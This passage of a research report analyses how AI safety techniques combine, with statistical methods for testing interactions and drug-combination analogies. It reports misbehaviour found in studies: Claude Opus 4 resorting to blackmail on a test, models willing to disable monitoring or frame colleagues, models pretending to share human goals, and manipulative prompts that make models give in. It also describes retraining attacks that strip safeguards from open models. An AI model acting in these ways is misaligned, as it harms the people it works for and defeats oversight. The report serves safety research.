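Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by combining techniques depends heavily on whether they fail under the same conditions. Suppose a developer has ten techniques, each of which is enough by itself when it works but fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and using ten techniques gives no more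 protection than using one.

For two techniques, a standard formula covers the cases in between. Let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of failing. Record each failure as 1 and each success as 0, so that technique 1 has an average of p₁ and a standard deviation of √(p₁(1−p₁)). The correlation ρ is the amount by which the chance of a joint failure exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

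P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If both techniques fail 10% of the time and ρ is 0.3, this is

0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037,

or 3.7%, compared with 1% under independence. Once the first technique has failed, the second fails 37% of the time instead of 10%. A correlation of only 0.11 is enough to double the risk of a joint failure. At −0.11 the two techniques never fail together. For two equally reliable techniques, the formula is the same as Bliss's rule with a correlation between the drugs.

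With more techniques, the risk that all fail together can be far higher than under independence, even when the correlation between any two is weak. Suppose ten techniques all fail under some condition that occurs 1% of the time, and otherwise fail independently about 9% of the time. Each then fails about 10% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.09. Yet all ten fail together at least 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as if they were fully independent.

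To find such shared conditions, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to pay a technique's cost, including any loss of performance;
- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training causes emergent misalignment;
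- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Rewards answers that a model prefers, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
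| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Changes the activations behind a trait | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, whose joint work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

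The first three techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training, but they share five weaknesses. Every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback, so adding AI feedback closes none of the gaps in human feedback. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only one condition on the list, dangerous generalisation, clearly defeats both. For the same reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

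Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They ran no experiments and didn't estimate how likely each condition is or how correlated any two techniques are. Counting shared conditions can't replace those estimates, since one likely condition may matter more than five unlikely ones. Some of the table's entries are also debatable. For example, iterated amplification is listed as free of problems with pretence and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

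The formula also assumes that each technique fails as often in combination as it does alone. That is reasonable for two separate filters on a model's output, but not for two rounds of training, because the second round can undo some of the first. Such antagonism makes the first technique fail more often, unlike correlated failure, where the second technique wastes effort because it fails on the same requests as the first.

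### Filtered data and circuit breaking

Anyone can download an open model's weights and retrain it, which often removes its safety training within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such models from learning about biological weapons. They removed documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stronger of their two filters removed 8–9% of all documents. They also used circuit breaking, which trains a small set of added weights to scramble a model's activations on dangerous subjects and preserve them elsewhere. Dung and Mai class this as representation engineering.

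O'Brien and colleagues tested all four arms: an unfiltered model, filtering alone, circuit breaking alone, and both. They measured dangerous knowledge with harmless proxy questions written by experts, then attacked the models in several ways.

The two defences failed under different attacks. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with only circuit breaking could withstand. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used unrelated encyclopedia articles. But filtering did not help when the prompt contained a scientific abstract with the answer, because the model could read the answer there. Circuit breaking prevented the model from using the abstract.

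Models with both defences had the best overall coverage. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made models more resistant to prompts containing 16 sample questions with answers, and to attacks that alter the model's activations. Results on the other tests were about the same.

O'Brien and colleagues call the defences complementary, which fits the evidence better than "synergistic" would. If the pair does as well against each attack as the better defence alone, its coverage improves without any interaction. This is independent action, with attacks in place of patients. The researchers didn't compare the results with a no-interaction rule, and these tests would often have been too easy to reveal synergy. Guessing gives 25% on a four-way multiple-choice question, so if one defence has lowered the score to that level, a second can't lower it much further.

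When an attacker retrained the model and also put the answer in the prompt, every version failed, including those with both defences. Retraining probably disabled circuit breaking, and the prompt supplied the knowledge that filtering had removed. Combined defences can therefore fail against two attacks used together even if they withstand each one separately.

Another addition to filtering seemed to weaken it. O'Brien and colleagues put documents with false information about biological threats into the last phase of pretraining, expecting to reduce dangerous knowledge further. Instead, the filtered models' test scores often rose. Judged by those scores, this is suppression, because the combination did worse than filtering alone. But false documents shouldn't teach a model true facts. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess the right answers. If so, the documents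 changed the test scores more than the underlying knowledge.

### Self-reports and inoculation prompting

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences against emergent misalignment, which was induced in GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes in art and similar matters. The first defence mixes self-reports into the training data. These are the original model's answers to questions about itself. The second is inoculation prompting, here with an instruction that calls the model a malicious, evil assistant. As with other inoculated models, some misalignment can remain and reappear under related prompts.

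Tagade and colleagues tested two defences, self-reports and inoculation, separately and together. In other experiments in the paper, the average misalignment score with neither defence was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Self-reports alone worked better than inoculation alone, and the combination worked better than either. The combination also left less misalignment under prompts related to the inoculation instruction.

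The score is the average of four tests, which cover false answers to common misconceptions, harmful answers to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring and willingness to frame a colleague. The two defences improved mostly different tests, which can make the average look synergistic even without an interaction on any single test. In this invented example with two tests, each defence eliminates one kind of misbehaviour and does not affect the other.

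| Measure | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on test 1 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour on test 2 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Bliss independence predicts the result on each test exactly. But when applied to the average across tests, it predicts 10%, so the observed 0% looks like synergy. An analysis of the real experiment would therefore have to check each test separately. Tagade and colleagues found that the combination gave a better total result, but they didn't compare it with a no-interaction rule, so their finding neither shows synergy nor rules it out.

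The doses weren't equal either, because inoculation adds no training examples while the self-reports made the dataset 50% larger. Models with both defences also picked up fewer of the unpopular tastes, so part of the improvement may come from learning less of the training data. The result covers one model and one dataset, and self-reports worked less well when the training data was insecure code.

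### Constitution documents, stories and advice

Anthropic's work on Claude combines more kinds of training but does less to separate their effects. Besides the advice data described earlier, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents discussing Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Both resemble ordinary pretraining documents, and none of the stories is specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

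Training on 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour compared with a model that had only the same general chat training. Training on a larger set of constitution documents and stories together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This second result compares using both with using neither, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether they interacted. The stories-only experiment can't be used to separate their effects because it used less data.

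The advice data can't simply be added to the comparison, because those experiments began with a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the advice alone cut its misbehaviour to about 1%. Even if the documents and stories made the advice twice as effective, the rate could fall by only about one more point, which would be hard to detect. Using less advice data would make an interaction easier to detect.

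Kutasov and colleagues write that teaching principles together with examples of good behaviour "appears to be the most effective strategy". This is an impression of which strategy has the largest total effect, so it is consistent with synergy, additivity or even mild antagonism between the two.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the gains survive later training. They prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model with different training data, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They report that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. However, a lasting lead isn't evidence of synergy. If two versions misbehave 40% and 20% of the time and the later training halves both rates, they end up at 20% and 10%, as expected under Bliss independence.

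According to Kutasov and colleagues, constitution documents, high-quality chat examples and varied reinforcement learning each help reduce Claude's misbehaviour. Each can help without synergy, which the FDA's standard for drug combinations doesn't require either. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on the original test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But Haiku 4.5 was also trained on scenarios very similar to that test, so its perfect score is weak evidence for the combination of documents, stories and advice.

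## How to test whether two training interventions interact

To test whether constitution documents make advice data more effective, or whether refusal training weakens honesty training, a developer has to train some models solely for the experiment. The experiment starts with the usual four arms. Because the effects of training last and depend on order, the developer also needs to apply the interventions in both orders, include a control for the effects of further training in general, and run every arm several times.

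### Seven arms

Suppose a developer wants to test two kinds of training, A and B. Every model goes through two rounds, and any round without A or B uses neutral training, N, which has as many examples and steps as the training it replaces but no safety content. Testing A before B takes four arms: N then N, A then N, N then B, and A then B. Testing the reverse order adds three more: B then N, N then A, and B then A.

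The neutral rounds (N) matter because any further training can weaken earlier safety training. If a model gives more bad answers after A then B than after A alone, B may have reversed some of A's effect, but almost any second round of training might have done the same. Comparing A then B with A then N separates these explanations.

Neutral training can also shift the outcome. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write shorter, plainer answers and measured how often it answered ambiguous questions about social groups when it should have said the answer was unknown. Compared with the untrained model, style training raised this rate by an average of 0.82 percentage points across three runs, while neutral training, on the same prompts with unedited answers, lowered it by 1.53 points. The effect of the style itself was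 therefore about 2.3 points, nearly three times the difference between the style-trained and untrained models.

Each arm needs several training runs with different seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model with six seeds. Error rates differed across seeds by 0.04 points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on another collection. The spread between seeds was 8.9 times the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of recordings. Testing on more recordings would have reduced only the latter.

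A result from one run per arm can disappear when researchers repeat the training. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) first reported that adapting a speech recogniser's upper layers beat adapting its middle layers by 1.52 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With three seeds per arm, the advantage fell to 0.83 points and the interval included zero. The results for the 144 ordered pairs of defences, each run once, could also disappear with more runs.

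Seven arms with five seeds each require 35 finished models. The developer can save some work by training one model on A and then continuing from it once with N and once with B. This also removes some noise from the comparison between those two arms, because an unusually good first round helps both.

Before training starts, the developer should write down the outcome, the rule for what counts as no interaction, and the smallest interaction that would matter. The test also has to detect bad answers equally well in every arm, but it may not. Han used two automatic detectors to check whether answers about investments included the expected warnings. Agreement between the detectors ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, depending on which version of the model wrote the answers.

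### The verdict depends on the scale

Suppose a model gives bad answers 40% of the time with neither intervention, 20% with intervention A alone, 20% with intervention B alone, and 10% with both. Whether A and B interact depends on how the developer compares the rates.

| Scale | Expected rate with both | Verdict on the observed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios (Bliss independence) | 10% | No interaction |
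| Differences | 0% | Antagonism |
| Log-odds | 8.6% | Slight antagonism |

On the ratio scale, each intervention halves the rate of bad answers, so both together should reduce it from 40% to 10%. On the difference scale, each removes 20 percentage points, so both should reduce it to 0%. On the odds scale, we divide the number of bad answers by the number of good ones. The odds are 0.667 with neither intervention and 0.25 with either one, so each intervention multiplies them by 0.375. Both together should give odds of 0.667 × 0.375² = 0.094, or a rate of 8.6%. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds because it turns this multiplication into addition.

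The first two verdicts both accurately describe the same data. B halves the rate of bad answers whether or not the model has had A, but it prevents 20 bad answers per 100 when used alone and only 10 when added to A. Developers should look at the difference when deciding whether B is worth using, but the ratio is usually more informative about whether A changes how well B works.

A drawback of ratios is that the result depends on whether testers count bad answers or good ones. In this example, the model gives good answers 60% of the time with neither intervention and 80% with either one alone. Multiplying the ratios for good answers predicts 107% with both, which is impossible. Log-odds give the same prediction whichever kind of answer testers count.

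When bad answers are rare, ratios and log-odds give nearly the same prediction for the combination. If the rate is 10% with neither intervention and 2% with each alone, ratios predict 0.40% and log-odds predict 0.37%. Suppression doesn't depend on the scale, because it only requires the combination to do worse than one of the interventions alone. In other cases, developers should publish all four rates so that readers can apply another rule.

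### Rates near zero

Safety training often leaves so few bad answers that interactions are hard to detect. If A and B each lower the rate of bad answers from 10% to 2% when used alone, Bliss independence predicts a rate of 0.4% when they are combined. On a test with 400 requests, that is one or two bad answers. An observed rate of 1% would be four bad answers, 2.5 times the predicted rate, but a difference of two or three answers could easily be chance.

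A floor effect from grader errors can make two interventions look antagonistic when they don't interact. Suppose the true rate of bad answers is 10% with neither intervention, 2% with either one alone, and 0.4% with both, as Bliss independence predicts. If the grader wrongly flags 0.6% of good answers as bad, the measured rates are about 10.5%, 2.6% and 1.0%. Bliss independence applied to the first two measured rates predicts 0.6% with both, so the measured 1.0% looks like antagonism. This happens because the grader's mistakes barely change the rate with neither intervention but account for more than half of the measured rate with both.

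Checking the flagged answers by hand removes most of this error. Harder requests or smaller doses of training help with both problems, because they keep the rates well above zero. The result then applies to those requests and doses, but the interaction may differ at full strength.

### How many responses and how many runs

Statisticians can calculate in advance how many responses an experiment needs. Let p₀, p_A, p_B and p_AB be the rates in the four arms. The departure from Bliss independence on a logarithmic scale is

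L = ln p_AB + ln p₀ − ln p_A − ln p_B,

which is zero if the interventions don't interact. With n independent responses per arm, its variance is approximately the sum over the four arms of

(1 − p)/(np).

For rates of 10%, 2%, 2% and 1%, the four values of (1 − p)/p are 9, 49, 49 and 99, which add up to 206. L is the logarithm of 1% divided by the predicted 0.4%, or 0.916. To have an 80% chance of detecting this interaction at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

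n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 206/0.916²,

or about 1,900 responses per arm. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

Nearly half of the variance comes from the arm with both interventions, where bad answers are rarest. With rates of 40%, 20%, 20% and 25%, the combination would still leave 2.5 times as many bad answers as predicted, but about 120 responses per arm would be enough to detect the interaction.

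The responses have to be independent. A model tends to treat the same request the same way each time, so 100 requests answered 19 times each give the developer less information than 1,900 different requests answered once each.

These figures also leave out differences between training runs. Suppose the logarithm of the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a run one standard deviation above the mean has a rate about a third higher than typical. With r runs per arm, this adds 4 × 0.3²/r to the variance of L. With one run per arm, the developer could not reach an 80% chance of detecting the interaction even with unlimited responses. With five runs per arm, the developer would need about 1,200 responses from each model, and with ten, about 290. The actual requirements are somewhat higher because the developer also has to estimate how much the runs vary.

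### Interactions between prompts

Prompts are much easier to combine than rounds of training, because the same model can be used in every arm. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested all 32 combinations of five prompt features on six models. One feature was the standing instruction to the model, which put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were manipulative phrases in the user's message, such as a demand for obedience or an order to ignore facts that contradict the user (which the paper calls "reality denial"). In one experiment, the user also suggested a wrong answer to an exam question, and a judge model recorded whether the tested model gave in.

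An and colleagues analysed the results on the log-odds scale. They coded the standing instruction as S = −1 for accuracy and +1 for satisfaction, and each phrase as D = −1 when absent and +1 when present. For a single phrase, their equation has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β_S·S + β_D·D + β_SD·S·D,

where p is the chance of giving in. The last term is the interaction. The product S·D is +1 in two of the four arms and −1 in the other two, so the log-odds with both features differ from the no-interaction prediction by 4β_SD.

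For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and reality denial, β_S is 0.587, β_D is 0.103 and β_SD is −0.537. The table converts these into odds of giving in, relative to a prompt with neither the satisfaction instruction nor reality denial, with the other phrases averaged out.

| Prompt | Relative odds of giving in |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Satisfaction instruction only | 9.5 |
| Reality denial only | 3.6 |
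| Both, if they did not interact | 34 |
| Both, from the fitted equation | 4.0 |

The model gave in less often with both features than with the satisfaction instruction alone, which is suppression. The average effect of reality denial, β_D, would not have shown this on its own. It is small and not statistically significant because the denial phrase made the model more likely to give in under one instruction and less likely under the other.

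An and colleagues estimated 24 such interactions for giving in, four per model. Seven were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. All seven were antagonistic on the log-odds scale and occurred in the three closed models, with none in the three open Qwen models.

The equation leaves out interactions between the manipulative phrases, although the 32 combinations provide enough data to estimate them. The paper's tables also omit β₀, so readers can't use them to convert the odds into percentages and check whether the other antagonisms would also appear under Bliss independence.

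### Three or more interventions

Each additional intervention doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of k interventions takes 2^k arms. If order matters, the number grows much faster. The table leaves out the extra arms for neutral training.

| Interventions | All combinations | All combinations in every order | None, singles and pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
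| 3 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 | 56 |

Testing a balanced subset of the combinations takes fewer arms than testing all of them. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to small language models using 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two seeds, and measured the models' loss in predicting text. The largest interaction was between Muon, a method of updating the weights, and replacing most of the attention layers with another kind of layer. Muon lowered the loss by 0.063 without the new layers and by 0.038 with them.

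Testing only half the combinations of five changes makes some effects impossible to tell apart. For example, the interaction between two of the changes can't be separated from the three-way interaction among the other three. Training more copies of the same 16 models wouldn't help, because separating these effects requires testing the missing combinations.

Repeating the runs showed that the random variation was only 0.0036, not the roughly 0.020 that a standard statistical method had estimated from a single seed. Six of the ten pairwise interactions were then distinguishable from noise. Sengupta had also set 0.02 as the limit below which an interaction would be too small to matter in practice, and even the largest stayed below it after allowing for error. A researcher can use such a limit to conclude that an interaction is small, which a non-significant result alone would not justify.

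Another way to save arms is to test only pairs and predict the larger combinations from them. *Minimal biophysical model of combined antibiotic action* gives a formula for three drugs:

y_ABC = y_A·y_BC + y_B·y_AC + y_C·y_AB − 2y_A·y_B·y_C,

where each y is the growth that remains, as a fraction of growth without drugs. Any departure from this prediction is an emergent interaction, one that the pairs don't explain. The tuberculosis study in mice, *Use of multiple pharmacodynamic measures to deconstruct the Nix-TB regimen*, used the same approach for a three-drug treatment and found it accurate on quite different measures of infection, though it tested only that one treatment.

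The best evidence for predicting larger combinations from pairs comes from Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*. They measured all 45 pairs of ten antibiotics, estimated how much each drug changes the effective dose of the other, and used these estimates to predict the growth of *E. coli* in 115 combinations of three to ten drugs. The predictions explained 88–96% of the variation, compared with 50–85% for Bliss independence, and their errors were no larger than the differences between repeated measurements. But this method needs dose-response curves, which are rarely available for training. Whether a combination counted as synergistic again depended on the rule. The most synergistic of the 115 combinations by Bliss independence, in which three of the four drugs probably bind the same target, showed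 no interaction by Loewe additivity.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how often testing pairs is enough. *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* tested eight antibiotics in groups of up to five, including 13,608 five-drug combinations at various doses. Emergent interactions became more common as the number of drugs increased. In *High-throughput characterization of bacterial responses to complex mixtures of chemical pollutants*, Smith, Clegg and colleagues (2024) grew 12 strains of bacteria in all 255 mixtures of eight chemicals and found that emergent interactions became rarer in larger mixtures, with none involving seven or eight chemicals. Two-way and three-way interactions together explained 79% of the departures from the single-chemical prediction in mixtures of four chemicals, and this share fell steadily to 50% in the mixture of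 all eight.

The two studies also count interactions differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The antibiotic study applies fixed cut-offs, while Smith and colleagues require statistical significance. A five-way interaction combines measurements from many arms, so their errors accumulate. This noise can push more results past a fixed cut-off but makes significance harder to reach.

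The choice of formula can change whether a combination counts as synergistic or antagonistic. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, object that the antibiotic study predicts growth by multiplying but measures departures from that prediction by subtracting. Dividing instead always gives the same classification for two drugs, but may give a different one for three or more.

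Suppose three interventions each leave 50% of bad answers. A with B leaves 40%, A with C leaves 40%, and B with C leaves 25%. The formula above predicts that all three will leave 27.5%. Working with ratios throughout gives

0.40 × 0.40 × 0.25/(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.32,

or 32%. If the three together leave 30%, the emergent interaction is antagonistic by the first calculation and synergistic by the second.

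Chitra and colleagues argue that effects on growth rates should add, and reanalysed the antibiotic data on that basis. About 14% of the five-drug interactions changed direction. One combination went from strongly antagonistic (0.56) to slightly synergistic (−0.04), although the measurements were the same.

A developer can reasonably use results from the pairs to make a first prediction, but those results don't replace testing the full combination. That test takes little extra work, because the model with every intervention is usually the one the developer plans to release.

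### What drug regulators ask for

Showing that each drug contributes to a combination, as the FDA asks in its draft guidance, is usually easier than showing an interaction. Suppose the rate of bad answers is 40% with neither training intervention, 20% with either one alone and 12.5% with both. By the same kind of calculation as before, it takes about 390 responses per arm to show that the combination beats one of its parts, and about 2,600 per arm to show that it does worse than the 10% predicted by Bliss independence.

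Even so, trials with every arm take longer and need more patients, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The FDA "highly" recommends them where feasible, but accepts some alternatives. If there is evidence that one drug does nothing alone, a company may be able to leave out the arm that gets only that drug. A company can also start with every arm and drop those that look futile, provided it sets the rules for doing so in advance.

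Leaving out an arm would be risky in a training experiment, because an intervention can affect outcomes that seem unrelated to its purpose. For example, the unlearning method NPO by itself made one Gemma model give more harmful answers, though a developer might have assumed it would have no effect on them.

The FDA may also accept data from outside the trial in place of an arm, for example when a disease follows a highly predictable course and the combination's expected effect is large. The outside patients should be comparable to those in the trial, with outcomes measured in a similar way. The agency wants patient-level records and says published averages should generally be used only to suggest hypotheses. By the same standard, an AI developer who used a published result in place of an arm would need the same starting model, requests and grader, and the individual answers.

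The FDA still lists the guidance as a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* that several drugmakers and research groups that commented on it asked how the agency will judge each drug's contribution.
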